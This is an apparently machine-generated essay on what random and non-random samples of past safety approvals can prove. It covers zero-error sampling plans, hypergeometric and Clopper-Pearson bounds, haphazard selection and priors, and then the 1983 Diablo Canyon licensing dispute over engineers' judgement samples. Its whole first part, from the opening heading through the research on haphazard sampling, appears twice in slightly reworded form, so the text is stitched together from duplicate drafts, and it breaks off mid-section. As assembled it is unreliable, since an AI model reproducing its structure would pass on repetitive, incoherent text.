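# Confidence claims from non-random samples of safety-critical decisions

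## What a random sample of past decisions can prove

Acceptance sampling is a branch of statistics for judging a whole collection of items by examining some of them. Buyers use it to check shipments, and accountants use it to check ledgers. The same arithmetic works on past decisions, such as an inspector's approval of a weld or an engineer's sign-off on a calculation. Organisations that run dangerous equipment make thousands of these decisions. Redoing them all is impractical, so inspectors, regulators and auditors redo some and make a claim about the rest.

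Suppose an organisation has 200 safety approvals on file. A reviewer re-examines 59 of them and finds nothing wrong, and the organisation announces 95% confidence that at most 5% of its approvals are wrong. The announcement omits the most important fact, which is how the 59 were chosen. If they were chosen at random, a few lines of arithmetic support the claim, and even a slightly stronger one. If the reviewer or the organisation picked them instead, the arithmetic doesn't apply, because it assumes a random selection that never took place.

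### Determinations, frames and risks

Each approval is a *determination*, a recorded decision that something meets a safety requirement. A determination is a *false clearance* if the thing did not meet the requirement. The *population* is every determination that the claim covers, here all 200, and the *sampling frame* is the list from which the reviewer draws. The frame should match the population, but sometimes it doesn't. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a manual for the auditors who work for the US Congress, gives the example of estimating the average weight of male employees from a year-old staff list. However large the sample, the estimate is for last year's workforce. Likewise, an approval that is missing from the list cannot be selected, so no sample from that list supports a claim about it.

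Auditors already treat decisions as a population. The International Organization for Standardization's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022) covers "internal control events" over a period as well as batches of goods such as screws. In one of its worked examples, an auditor draws 32 incoming deliveries at random and checks whether staff signed each delivery note. All 32 notes are properly signed, so the auditor accepts the control as effective. But that audit counts only procedural lapses, and would pass a signed note for the wrong goods. Counting false clearances takes more work, because the reviewer has to go back to the goods (or the weld) and judge them again. The calculation then assumes that the new judgement is right. GAO's manual gives the example of a scale that reads one pound off, which makes the average one pound off at any sample size.

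A sampling plan sets how many items to examine and how many errors to tolerate. Its *operating characteristic curve* gives the probability of accepting a population at each possible error rate. *Consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting a population that falls short of the requirement. The Agricultural Marketing Service's *Standards for Sampling Plans*, a set of US federal plans for inspecting farm goods, sets this risk at a nominal 10%. For safety approvals, the "consumer" is anyone a false clearance would hurt, and a claim made with 95% confidence limits consumer's risk to 5%.

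### The zero-error rule

The simplest plan accepts the population only if the sample contains no error at all. To see how large the sample must be, suppose first that the list is very long and that a fraction *p* of the approvals on it are false clearances. A single random draw lands on a correct approval with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* draws all land on correct approvals is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

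The plan should make this probability small whenever *p* is unacceptably high. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the zero-error rule:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 5%, *n* is 58.4, which rounds up to 59. For *p* = 1%, it is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. If 5% or more of the clearances on a long list were false, 59 random draws would include at least one false clearance at least 95% of the time, so finding none is evidence that the rate is below 5%. Since ln(0.05) is approximately −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p* for small *p*, *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Claiming that fewer than one approval in a thousand is wrong therefore requires about 3,000 re-examinations that find no wrong approvals.

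The rule appears in regulations, usually without its derivation. A US regulation on auditing fuel producers' records, reprinted by the J. J. Keller Compliance Network (2020), calls for a simple random sample of 29 from any list of 66 or more. It permits other sample sizes that correspond to 95% confidence, an expected error rate of zero and a tolerable rate of 10%. Putting *p* = 10% into the formula gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29. ISO's sample of 32 delivery notes matches the formula for *p* = 5% at 80% confidence.

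### Finite lists

The organisation in the example doesn't have a very long list. It has 200 approvals, and the reviewer never examines the same one twice, so each correct approval drawn leaves slightly fewer correct ones behind. This helps the reviewer. Write *N* for the number of approvals on the list and *D* for the number of false clearances among them. The probability that a random sample of *n* misses all *D* is

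C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The denominator counts every possible sample and the numerator counts the samples that avoid every false clearance. Statisticians call the distribution behind this formula hypergeometric. For 59 out of 200 it produces these values, which are points on the plan's operating characteristic curve:

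| False clearances among the 200 | Chance that a random 59 contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5% |
| 2 | 49.6% |
| 4 | 24.4% |
| 6 | 11.9% |
| 8 | 5.7% |
| 9 | 4.0% |
| 20 | 0.06% |

If nine of the 200 approvals were false clearances, the sample would contain none of them only 4.0% of the time. With eight, this would happen 5.7% of the time, slightly too often to rule out at the 5% level. The reviewer who finds no error can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 8 of the 200 approvals (4%) are wrong, which is slightly better than the 5% in the announcement.

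Edwards (2018), in *Sampling for Confidence*, words the claim the same way for a population of 1,066 canisters of spent nuclear fuel. If a random sample of 58 contains no unacceptable canisters, there is at least 95% confidence that fewer than 53 in the population are unacceptable. Lowering that limit to fewer than ten, or 1%, requires a sample of 275.

The upper limit is higher for the approvals that nobody rechecked. If the sample was clean, any false clearances must be among the other 141, and 8 out of 141 is 5.7%. The organisation can therefore claim that at most 4% of all its approvals were false clearances, but not that at most 5% of the unchecked ones were. The second claim would require ruling out eight errors, which the sample falls just short of doing.

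The table also shows that a list with only two false clearances, a rate of 1%, fails the zero-error plan half the time. An organisation whose approvals are very good but imperfect should therefore expect to fail fairly often, which gives it a motive to look for some other way of choosing the 59.

When a list is short, a random sample must cover a large fraction of it to support a strong claim. One example is the inventory of special nuclear material at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. Items with an intact tamper-indicating seal needed no new measurement, while unsealed items were measured if they were randomly selected. In *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, Wendelberger calculated the sample sizes needed under a 2011 Department of Energy standard. For the most sensitive category of material, the standard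 required 95% confidence of detecting a 3% defect rate, which means measuring 63 items on a list of 100. If three of the 100 items are defective, a random sample of 63 misses all three with probability (37 × 36 × 35) / (100 × 99 × 98), or 4.8%. With a sample of 62, the probability is 5.2%, which is too high to meet the standard.

| Items on the list | Sample to detect 3% defects | Sample to detect 5% | Sample to detect 10% |
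|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 36 | 22 |
| 100 | 63 | 45 | 25 |
| 200 | 78 | 51 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 57 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 59 | 29 |

These are Wendelberger's figures, all at 95% confidence. Within each column, the required sample hardly grows once the list is long, but for a short list it includes most of the items. To detect 3% on a list of 50, the laboratory would have to measure 46 items, so it may as well measure them all.

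On a short list, a percentage may not correspond to a whole number of defects. For example, 3% of 78 items is 2.34. Wendelberger averages over lists with two defects and lists with three, which gives a sample of 58. That sample misses both defects 6.3% of the time if there are two, and all three 1.5% of the time if there are three, so the 95% confidence holds only on average. Stating the claim as a count ("at most 8 of the 200") avoids this problem.

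Some safety claims amount to saying that every approval was correct, and random sampling is nearly useless for supporting them. If one of 200 approvals was wrong, a random sample of *n* will miss it with probability (200 − *n*)/200, so a reviewer must examine 190 approvals to reduce that probability to 5%.

Working engineers often accept weaker statistical assurance. *Guideline for Sampling in the Commercial-Grade Item Acceptance Process* (1999), from the US power industry's research institute, EPRI, recommends that a nuclear plant examine 31 parts from a lot of 200 before using the lot in safety equipment, and accept the lot if all 31 are good. By the hypergeometric formula, finding no bad parts among the 31 gives 95% confidence that at most 16 of the 200 (8%) are bad. EPRI speaks of "reasonable assurance" and acknowledges that much of it comes from other sources, such as knowledge of the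 supplier and tests after installation.

### Samples that contain errors

Suppose the reviewer finds one false clearance among the 59. The organisation can no longer pass a zero-error plan, but the sample still supports a bound. The usual one is the Clopper-Pearson bound, after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. The idea is to look for the error rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 5% of the time. For *x* errors in a sample of *n*, the bound is the value of *p* at which the probability of finding *x* errors or fewer equals 0.05. With one error in 59 the equation is

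(1 − *p*)^59 + 59*p*(1 − *p*)^58 = 0.05

The first term is the chance of no errors and the second is the chance of exactly one. The solution is *p* = 7.8%. If the sample contains no errors, the second term disappears and the equation gives 4.95%, as the zero-error rule does. If it contains two errors, the bound rises to 10.3%.

The same reasoning works with the hypergeometric formula. If a sample of 59 decisions from a list of 200 contains one false clearance, the upper confidence bound is 13 wrong decisions in the list, compared with 8 when the sample contains none. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) gives exact intervals for finite lists that bound the number from both below and above, with the smallest possible average width.

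GAO's manual uses a rougher method that suits high error rates. In its example, auditors find 36 unfilled orders in a random sample of 100 from 12,000 orders and estimate a total of 4,320, give or take 1,204. The margin is calculated from the error rate in the sample, so a sample with no errors would have a margin of zero and would seem to prove that none of the 12,000 orders had errors. False clearances are hopefully rare, so the exact bounds are the right method for them.

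Fixing an unwelcome error and then drawing a new sample breaks the sampling plan, because it gives a bad list another chance to pass. If exactly 5% of a long list is wrong, one random sample of 59 comes out clean 4.8% of the time, but at least one of two samples comes out clean 9.5% of the time, so a second attempt nearly doubles the consumer's risk. Second samples are legitimate if the plan provides for them from the start. In an ISO example, a buyer of screws who tolerates 3% failures at 80% confidence inspects 63, accepts the lot if all are good and rejects it if five or more are bad. If one to four are bad, the buyer inspects another 228 and accepts the lot if the total number of bad screws is eight or fewer. A plan can also allow one error in a single sample from the outset, but the sample must then be 93 instead of 59 to support a claim of at most 5% wrong at 95% confidence.

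### What the random draw contributes

If nine of 200 approvals are false clearances, 4.0% of the possible sets of 59 approvals contain none of the nine. That proportion is the same however the reviewer chooses the sample. It is also the *probability* that the sample misses all nine if every set of 59 was equally likely to be examined, which selection by a chance mechanism ensures. The derivation uses random selection only in this step, but every later step depends on it.

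The derivation needs little else. The errors don't have to be spread evenly through the files, and the approvals don't have to resemble each other. For manufactured parts, EPRI likewise notes that how uniform a lot is plays no role in calculating the curve. A dishonest inspector could have put the nine false clearances anywhere and the 4.0% would stand, so long as he couldn't foresee the draw or change the records after it. The draw does have to select single approvals, since picking whole inspectors and rechecking all their work requires a different formula.

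Haphazard choice, where the reviewer pulls files without any conscious pattern, is not random sampling. The Agricultural Marketing Service warns in its definition of random sampling that haphazard choice is generally insufficient, and prescribes devices such as random number tables to remove "subjective biases inherent in personal choice." NIST's *Handbook 133, Checking the Net Contents of Packaged Goods* (2011), written for inspectors who check whether packages hold what their labels state, requires that every package have an equal chance of selection, regardless of its position in the lot or its contents.

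There is experimental evidence that people can't pick a random sample unaided. Thomas Hall and three other accounting researchers asked 142 accounting students to pick haphazard samples from two simulated populations, one of items in inventory bins and one of vouchers (*Research Summary 22*, Journal of Accountancy, 2001). Size and location influenced what the students picked. Some experts had recommended doubling the sample to correct this, but when the researchers tested that, the larger samples were skewed in much the same way. The participants were students and the populations were artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to working inspectors. I'd still be wary of relying on experience to remove the bias, because it isn't conscious.

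## What a random sample of past decisions can prove

Acceptance sampling is a statistical method for judging a whole collection of items by examining some of them. Buyers use it on shipments and accountants use it on ledgers. The same arithmetic applies to past decisions, such as an inspector's approval of a weld or an engineer's sign-off on a calculation. Organisations that run dangerous equipment make thousands of these decisions, which is too many to redo in full, so inspectors, regulators and auditors redo some and then make a claim about the rest.

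Suppose an organisation has 200 safety approvals on file. A reviewer re-examines 59 of them and finds nothing wrong, and the organisation announces 95% confidence that at most 5% of its approvals are wrong. The organisation leaves out the most important fact, how those 59 were chosen. If they were chosen at random, simple arithmetic supports the claim, and even a slightly stronger one. If the reviewer or the organisation picked them, the arithmetic doesn't apply, because it assumes random selection.

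### Determinations, frames and risks

Each approval is a *determination*, a recorded decision that something meets a safety requirement. A determination is a *false clearance* if the thing did not actually meet the requirement. The *population* is every determination that the claim covers, here all 200, and the *sampling frame* is the list from which the reviewer draws the sample. The frame should match the population, but sometimes it doesn't. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a manual for the auditors who work for the US Congress, gives the example of estimating the average weight of male employees from a year-old staff list. However large the sample, the estimate applies to last year's workforce. Likewise, an approval that is missing from the list cannot be selected, so no sample from that list supports a claim about it.

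Auditors already treat decisions as a population to sample from. The International Organization for Standardization's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2022) covers "internal control events" over a period as well as batches of manufactured goods. In one of its worked examples, an auditor draws 32 incoming deliveries at random and checks whether staff signed each delivery note. All 32 notes are properly signed, so the auditor accepts the control as effective. That audit counts lapses of procedure, so a signed note for the wrong goods would pass. Counting false clearances takes more work because the reviewer has to re-examine the goods (or the weld) and make a new judgement. The arithmetic then assumes that the new judgement is right. GAO's manual gives the example of a scale that reads one pound off, which makes the average one pound off at any sample size.

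A sampling plan fixes how many items to examine and how many errors to tolerate. Its *operating characteristic curve* gives the probability of accepting a population at each possible error rate. *Consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting a population that falls short of the requirement. The Agricultural Marketing Service's *Standards for Sampling Plans*, a set of US federal plans for inspecting farm goods, puts this risk at a nominal 10%. In safety approvals, the "consumer" is anyone a false clearance would hurt, and a claim made with 95% confidence limits the risk to 5%.

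### The zero-error rule

The simplest plan accepts the population only if the sample contains no error at all. To see how large the sample must be, suppose first that the list is very long and that a fraction *p* of the approvals on it are false clearances. A single random draw lands on a correct approval with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *n* draws all land on correct approvals is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

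The plan should make this probability small whenever *p* is unacceptably high. Setting it equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the zero-error rule:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 5%, *n* is 58.4, which rounds up to 59. For *p* = 1%, it is 298.1, which rounds up to 299. So if 5% or more of a long list were wrong, 59 random draws would turn up at least one false clearance at least 95% of the time, and finding none in 59 draws is therefore evidence that the rate is below 5%. Since ln(0.05) is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* for small *p*, *n* is approximately 3/*p*. A claim that fewer than one approval in a thousand is wrong therefore needs about 3,000 re-examinations that find no errors.

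The rule appears in regulations, usually without its derivation. Under a US regulation on auditing fuel producers' records, reprinted by the J. J. Keller Compliance Network (2020), auditors can draw a simple random sample of 29 from any list of 66 or more, or calculate their own sample size using 95% confidence, an expected error rate of zero and a tolerable error rate of 10%. With *p* = 10%, the formula gives 28.4, which rounds up to 29. With *p* = 5% and 80% confidence, it gives ISO's sample of 32 delivery notes.

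### Finite lists

The organisation in the example doesn't have a very long list. It has 200 approvals, and the reviewer never examines the same one twice, so each correct approval drawn leaves slightly fewer correct ones behind. This helps the reviewer. Write *N* for the number of approvals on the list and *D* for the number of false clearances among them. The probability that a random sample of *n* misses all *D* is

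C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The denominator counts every possible sample and the numerator counts the samples that avoid every false clearance. Statisticians call the distribution behind this formula hypergeometric. For 59 out of 200 it produces these values, which are points on the plan's operating characteristic curve:

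| False clearances among the 200 | Chance that a random 59 contains none of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.5% |
| 2 | 49.6% |
| 4 | 24.4% |
| 6 | 11.9% |
| 8 | 5.7% |
| 9 | 4.0% |
| 20 | 0.06% |

If the list had nine false clearances, a random sample would miss all of them only 4.0% of the time. If it had eight, the sample would miss all of them 5.7% of the time, which is slightly too often to rule out eight at the 5% level. The reviewer who finds no error can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 8 of the 200 approvals are wrong. This limit of 4% is slightly better than the 5% in the announcement.

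Edwards (2018), in *Sampling for Confidence*, words the claim the same way for a population of 1,066 canisters of spent nuclear fuel. If a random sample of 58 contains no unacceptable canisters, there is more than 95% confidence that fewer than 53 in the population are unacceptable. Lowering that limit to fewer than ten, or about 1%, requires a sample of 275 with no unacceptable canisters.

The percentage is a little higher for the approvals that nobody rechecked. If the sample contained no false clearances, any that exist must be among the other 141 approvals, and 8 out of 141 is 5.7%. The organisation may therefore claim that at most 4% of all its approvals were false clearances, but not that at most 5% of the unchecked ones were. The second claim would require ruling out eight false clearances, which the sample narrowly fails to do.

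The table also shows that a list with only two false clearances, a rate of 1%, fails a zero-error plan half the time. An organisation whose approvals are very good but imperfect should therefore expect to fail fairly often, which gives it a motive to choose the 59 some other way.

When a list is small, a random sample must cover a large fraction of it to detect a low defect rate with high confidence. Los Alamos National Laboratory, the US nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, used random sampling to check its inventories of special nuclear material. Items without a tamper-indicating seal were measured again if they were randomly selected. In *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification*, Wendelberger calculated the sample sizes needed under a 2011 Department of Energy standard. For the most sensitive category of material, the standard required 95% confidence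 of detecting a defect rate of 3%, which takes 63 measurements on a list of 100 items. If three of the 100 items are defective, a random sample of 63 misses all three with probability (37 × 36 × 35) / (100 × 99 × 98), or 4.8%. With 62 measurements the probability would be 5.2%, which is above the 5% allowed.

| Items on the list | Sample to detect 3% defects | Sample to detect 5% | Sample to detect 10% |
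|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 36 | 22 |
| 100 | 63 | 45 | 25 |
| 200 | 78 | 51 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 57 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 98 | 59 | 29 |

These are Wendelberger's figures, all at 95% confidence. Once the list is long, the required sample hardly grows as the list gets longer. A short list requires sampling most of the items. To detect 3% on a list of 50, the laboratory would have to measure 46, so it may as well measure them all.

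A percentage of a short list may not be a whole number of items: 3% of 78, for example, is 2.34. Wendelberger handles this by averaging over lists with two defects and lists with three, which gives a sample of 58. That sample misses both defects 6.3% of the time if the list has two, and all three 1.5% of the time if it has three, so the 95% confidence holds only on average. Stating the claim as a count, such as "at most 8 of the 200", avoids the problem.

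Some safety claims amount to a claim that every approval is correct. Random sampling is nearly useless for proving this. If one of 200 approvals is wrong, a random sample of *n* misses it with probability (200 − *n*)/200, so a reviewer must examine 190 approvals to reduce that probability to 5%.

Working engineers often accept weaker statistical support. Under the normal plan in *Guideline for Sampling in the Commercial-Grade Item Acceptance Process* (1999), from the US power industry's research institute, EPRI, a nuclear plant examines 31 parts from a lot of 200 and accepts the lot if all 31 are good. By the hypergeometric formula, finding no bad parts among the 31 supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that at most 16 of the 200 (8%) are bad. EPRI speaks of "reasonable assurance" and openly says that much of it comes from other sources, such as knowledge of the supplier and tests after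 installation.

### Samples that contain errors

Suppose the reviewer finds one false clearance among the 59. The organisation can no longer pass a zero-error plan, but the sample still supports a bound. The usual one is the Clopper-Pearson bound, after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. The idea is to look for the error rate at which a result this good or better would happen only 5% of the time. For *x* errors in a sample of *n*, the bound is the value of *p* at which the probability of finding *x* errors or fewer equals 0.05. With one error in 59 the equation is

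(1 − *p*)^59 + 59*p*(1 − *p*)^58 = 0.05

The left-hand side adds the chance of no error to the chance of exactly one. The solution is *p* = 7.8%. For a sample with no errors, only the first term remains, and the solution is 4.95%, the same bound as the zero-error rule gives. With two errors, the bound rises to 10.3%.

The same reasoning works with the hypergeometric formula. Finding one false clearance in a sample of 59 from 200 decisions supports the claim that at most 13 of the 200 are wrong, compared with at most 8 for a clean sample. For claims with both a lower and an upper limit, *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) provides exact intervals for finite lists with the smallest possible average size.

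GAO's manual uses a rougher method that suits high error rates. In its example, auditors find 36 unfilled orders in a sample of 100 from 12,000 orders and conclude that the total is 4,320, give or take 1,204. The margin is calculated from the sample's error rate, so a sample with no errors would give a margin of zero and seem to prove that there are no errors in the whole population. False clearances are hopefully rare, so the exact bounds are the right tool for estimating them.

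An organisation that finds an error in its sample breaks the plan if it fixes the error and draws again. If exactly 5% of a long list is wrong, the chance that a random sample of 59 contains no errors is 4.8%, but the chance that at least one of two such samples contains none is 9.5%, so a second attempt nearly doubles the consumer's risk. Second samples are legitimate if the plan provides for them from the start. In an ISO example, a buyer of screws who tolerates 3% failures at 80% confidence inspects 63, accepts the lot if all are good and rejects it if five or more are bad. If one to four are bad, the buyer inspects another 228 and accepts the lot if the total number of bad screws is eight or fewer. A plan that allows one error from the outset needs a sample of 93 instead of 59 to support a claim of at most 5% errors at 95% confidence.

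### What the random draw contributes

If nine of 200 approvals are false clearances, 4.0% of the possible sets of 59 approvals contain none of the nine. This is a count, so it holds however the reviewer chooses the 59. It becomes the probability of missing all nine if we assume that every set of 59 was equally likely to be examined. Choosing the set at random makes that assumption true, and this is the only step in the derivation that requires random selection.

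The derivation requires few other assumptions. The errors don't have to be spread evenly through the files, and the approvals don't have to resemble each other. EPRI makes this point about manufactured parts, noting that the uniformity of a lot plays no role in calculating the curve. The 4.0% would still hold if a dishonest inspector had chosen where to put the nine false clearances, so long as he couldn't foresee the draw or change the records after it. The draw does have to be of individual approvals, since picking whole inspectors and rechecking all their work requires a different formula.

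Haphazard choice, where the reviewer pulls files with no conscious pattern, looks like random sampling but gives no such guarantee. In defining random sampling, the Agricultural Marketing Service warns that haphazard choice is generally insufficient and points to random number tables as a way to remove the biases of personal choice. NIST's *Handbook 133, Checking the Net Contents of Packaged Goods* (2011), a manual for package inspectors, requires that every package have an equal chance of selection, wherever it sits in the lot and whatever it contains.

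Experimental evidence suggests that people struggle to pick random samples unaided. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Research Summary 22* (2001), Thomas Hall and three other accounting researchers describe asking 142 accounting students to pick haphazard samples from two simulated populations, one of items in inventory bins and one of vouchers. Size and location influenced what the students picked. The researchers also tested doubling the sample size, which some experts had recommended as a remedy, but the larger samples were skewed in much the same way. Because the study used students and simulated populations, the size of the effect may be different for working inspectors.

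Adding more files doesn't fix a haphazard sample. If 20 of the 200 approvals are wrong and all 20 sit in a back cabinet the reviewer never opens, a haphazard sample of 59 from the front will contain no errors, and neither will one of 118. A random sample of 59 would miss all 20 about once in 1,700 draws. The haphazard sample could support a confidence claim if the reviewer's habits had nothing to do with which approvals are wrong, but that assumption about the reviewer and the filing system needs its own evidence.

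A reviewer can sample dangerous items more heavily without losing the guarantee, as long as every item's chance of selection is known and above zero. Suppose 50 of the 200 approvals concern high-hazard equipment. The reviewer includes each of these with probability 0.8 and each of the 150 routine ones with probability 0.2, independently, which gives about 70 files, and all of them turn out to be correct. In the worst case, every false clearance is a routine one. The sample would miss all *D* of them with probability 0.8^*D*, which first drops below 5% at *D* = 14, so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that at most 13 of the 200 are wrong. For the high-hazard group alone, the probability is 0.2^*D*, which drops below 5% at *D* = 2, so at most one of those 50 is wrong, at the same confidence. The unequal chances therefore give a tighter limit for the high-hazard group than for the whole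 set. If the reviewer does find errors, the estimate has to weight each one by the inverse of its selection probability, so a routine error counts as five and a high-hazard error as 1.25.

One proposal for Edwards's canisters was to test one from each train, which would take 214 tests if trains carried five canisters and 356 if they carried three. Edwards calculated that if a random sample contained no bad canisters, fewer than 14 of all 1,066 would be bad for a sample of 214, and fewer than 8 for a sample of 356, both at 95% confidence. Testing one canister per train doesn't produce a simple random sample of the 1,066, but the same bounds hold if a chance mechanism picks the canister within each train. With trains of five, every canister then has a known chance of at least one in five of being tested, so the probability of missing *D* bad ones is at most 0.8^*D*, which gives the bound of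 fewer than 14. Neither bound holds if the crew tests whichever canister is easiest to reach.

An outsider may reasonably want proof that the sample was drawn at random. ISO's *Random sampling and randomization procedures* (2009) describes methods that use mechanical devices, printed tables and computer algorithms, and includes information to help others audit the result.

### Confidence and probability

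The 95% in "95% confidence that at most 8 are wrong" describes the procedure. As GAO's manual explains, the sample is what varies. A reviewer who draws at random and computes the bound this way will get a limit at or above the true number of false clearances in at least 19 draws out of 20, whatever that number is. The calculation doesn't support a claim of "a 95% chance that at most 8 are wrong", because the number of false clearances in the files is fixed, and either it exceeds 8 or it doesn't.

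Calculating a probability about this particular list requires a *prior*, a statement of how likely the various error counts were before the sample was drawn. The result can depend heavily on the prior. Suppose, as an invented example, that every list is either good, with 2 false clearances, or bad, with 10. A random sample of 59 contains no false clearances in 49.6% of draws from a good list and 2.8% of draws from a bad one. After such a sample, the confidence bound is the same whatever the prior, but the probability that this list is bad is about 5% if half of all lists are bad and 33% if nine in ten are.

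People with no particular opinion often use the uniform prior, which treats every number of false clearances from 0 to 200 as equally likely. After a sample of 59 approvals with no errors, it gives a 3.8% probability that nine or more of the 200 are wrong. This is close to the 4.0% in the table, so the uniform prior roughly reproduces the naive reading in this case. It also gives a 70% probability that at least one of the 141 unexamined approvals is wrong.

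The two kinds of statement can differ much more. In *Plans for Acceptance Sampling by Attributes When Observations Are Destructive*, Bernburg and Klauenberg (2025) examined an international standard whose plans hold consumer's risk to roughly 10%. They considered the items left after testing, which are the ones that matter when testing destroys the items sampled. One plan aims to keep defects below 2% by testing 50 items from a lot of 90 and accepting the lot if all 50 are good. A single bad item among the remaining 40 would exceed 2%, and under a uniform prior, the probability that an accepted lot contains at least one is 44%.

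Bernburg and Klauenberg also note that the prior may depend on who is deciding. The consumer chooses one prior to calculate the consumer's risk, and the producer chooses another to calculate the producer's risk. A regulator who has had bad experiences with an organisation and the organisation's own management can look at the same clean sample of 59, agree that the bound is 8 of 200, and still disagree widely about whether the approvals are sound.

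## Diablo Canyon: a plant design checked by engineers' choice of sample

In 1983 statisticians and engineers disagreed before a nuclear licensing tribunal about what a non-random sample can show. The case concerned Diablo Canyon, a plant that the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E) had built near Avila Beach, California. Its design contained many thousands of determinations that a pipe, cable or valve met the criteria in the licence application. Reviewers had used engineering judgement to choose which parts of the design to recheck. They rechecked a large part of it and concluded that the rest was sound enough.

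### The wrong drawing

On 22 September 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed PG&E to load fuel into Unit 1 and test it at up to 5% of full power. Six days later PG&E reported that someone had mistakenly used a drawing of Unit 2, which is a mirror image of Unit 1, when calculating how an earthquake would affect equipment and pipes inside Unit 1's containment building. NRC staff then found serious weaknesses in PG&E's design quality assurance, the routine checks meant to catch such errors. On 19 November the Commission suspended the licence.

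To get its licence back, PG&E had to complete an independent design verification programme. The Commission's order covered earthquake-related work that contractors had done before June 1978. In a letter the same day, the NRC staff required a second round of verification before the plant could run above 5% power. The second round covered the contractors' non-seismic work from the same period, all their later work, and PG&E's in-house design. Four engineering firms carried out the programme, with Teledyne Engineering Services in charge.

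Zerbe (1983), in *Diablo Canyon License Suspension*, sent the commissioners testimony from these firms and the NRC staff about what they had done. They began by sampling the seismic design and found so many problems that in the summer of 1982 PG&E decided to redo essentially all of it. A joint team from PG&E and the Bechtel Power Corporation made the new calculations, which led to thousands of minor modifications to steel frames and supports. The independent reviewers then sampled the new work, reading about 200 packages of calculations in detail.

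### Three systems and five concerns

To check the non-seismic design, the reviewers chose three systems and examined the design of each from end to end, which they called a vertical slice. Nobody redid the full non-seismic design. The reviewers picked the auxiliary feedwater system partly because it often features in the accident sequences that dominate risk studies. The second system, control-room ventilation, moves air instead of water, and an outside contractor had helped design it. The third was the safety-related part of the 4,160-volt electrical system, which powers other safety equipment. Together, the three included work by every PG&E group responsible for non-seismic system design. The reviewers also checked two kinds of analysis supplied by contractors, one of radiation doses and the other of temperature, pressure and humidity.

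When an error looked likely to recur elsewhere, the reviewers called for a horizontal slice, a search for that error in the other systems. One search concerned the heat and pressure after a steam pipe bursts, in which safety equipment has to keep working. A contractor had calculated these conditions with a computer program called CONTEMPT. The reviewers recalculated them for two locations with their own program. They found that CONTEMPT gave lower temperatures than theirs and couldn't properly model adjacent compartments, and that the contractor had prepared its input data badly. Because the contractor had used CONTEMPT for other areas too, PG&E's team redid all the pressure and temperature analyses with a third program. The reviewers examined about a dozen of the new calculations and found them satisfactory.

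They ended up with five "generic concerns" to follow through the plant:

- the redundancy of equipment and power supplies in systems that the two units shared
- the choice of design pressures and temperatures, and of pressure differences across power-operated valves
- conditions after a pipe rupture outside containment
- the separation of electrical circuits, and their ability to survive a single failure
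- the effects of jets from ruptured pipes inside containment

PG&E's team looked for each of these in all the safety-related systems the company had designed. It also did a separate functional review of part of every such system, which the independent reviewers had not asked for. One PG&E witness estimated that the two programmes together covered about 75% of the non-seismic engineering work, but admitted the figure was soft. The plant's opponents replied that the independent reviewers had covered only 23% of the design elements. The tribunal gave both figures in its decision, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1984) published among its rulings for March, and pointed out that an amount of engineering work and a count of design elements are very different measures.

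### The case against the sample

The opponents were the Governor of California and a coalition that included the San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace. They argued in contentions 1(c) and 2(c) that neither the independent reviewers nor PG&E's own team had statistically valid samples from which to draw conclusions.

Two statisticians testifying for the coalition, Kempthorne and Samaniego (1983), argued in *Direct Testimony of Dr. Peter J. Kempthorne and Dr. Francisco J. Samaniego* that anyone who draws conclusions about all the items from examining some of them is making a statistical inference, whether or not they call it one. They said that there is no rigorous way to make that inference from a judgement sample, and that the size of its error is impossible to assess.

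They also objected to how the reviewers had classified findings. The programme's plan required reviewers to open a file on any "significant" departure from the original design, but gave no explicit criteria for significance. Deciding what counts as significant after seeing the results can bias the conclusions, even when the sample is random.

Kempthorne and Samaniego proposed stratified random sampling instead, with engineers still doing much of the planning. The engineers would define the population, divide it into groups of similar items and decide how precise the answer had to be. Items would then be chosen at random from each group.

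George Apostolakis, an engineering professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had studied the risks of nuclear plants for ten years. In *Direct Testimony of George Apostolakis* (1983), he argued that PG&E had unknowingly replaced the usual licensing question, whether a design meets the criteria, with the question of how likely it is to meet them. PG&E could have answered the first question by checking everything and fixing the errors. Checking only part of the design can at best give the probability that the whole complies. That approach requires random samples and a rule for deciding what probability is good enough, and the programme had neither.

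He then considered the errors in the three systems that fell outside the five generic concerns, which the reviewers called "random errors". If the three systems were representative of the others, he argued, similar errors remained in the unexamined parts. If they were unrepresentative, the sample provided almost no information about the rest of the design and no basis for confidence in it.

If the three systems were harder to design than the others, they would probably contain more errors, and the rest of the plant would be better than the sample suggested. Apostolakis objected to this argument too, because managers may recognise the complex problems and give them to their best engineers. A sample aimed at complex designs would then underrepresent the people most likely to make mistakes. He had no evidence that this had happened at Diablo Canyon, but the reviewers, who were drawing a conclusion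 about the unexamined systems, had no evidence to rule it out.

### Why the engineers rejected statistics

When the NRC staff reviewed the plan for the second phase in 1982, they wrote that "rigorous statistical techniques are largely inappropriate for a design verification program." The testimony that Zerbe circulated gives their reasons.

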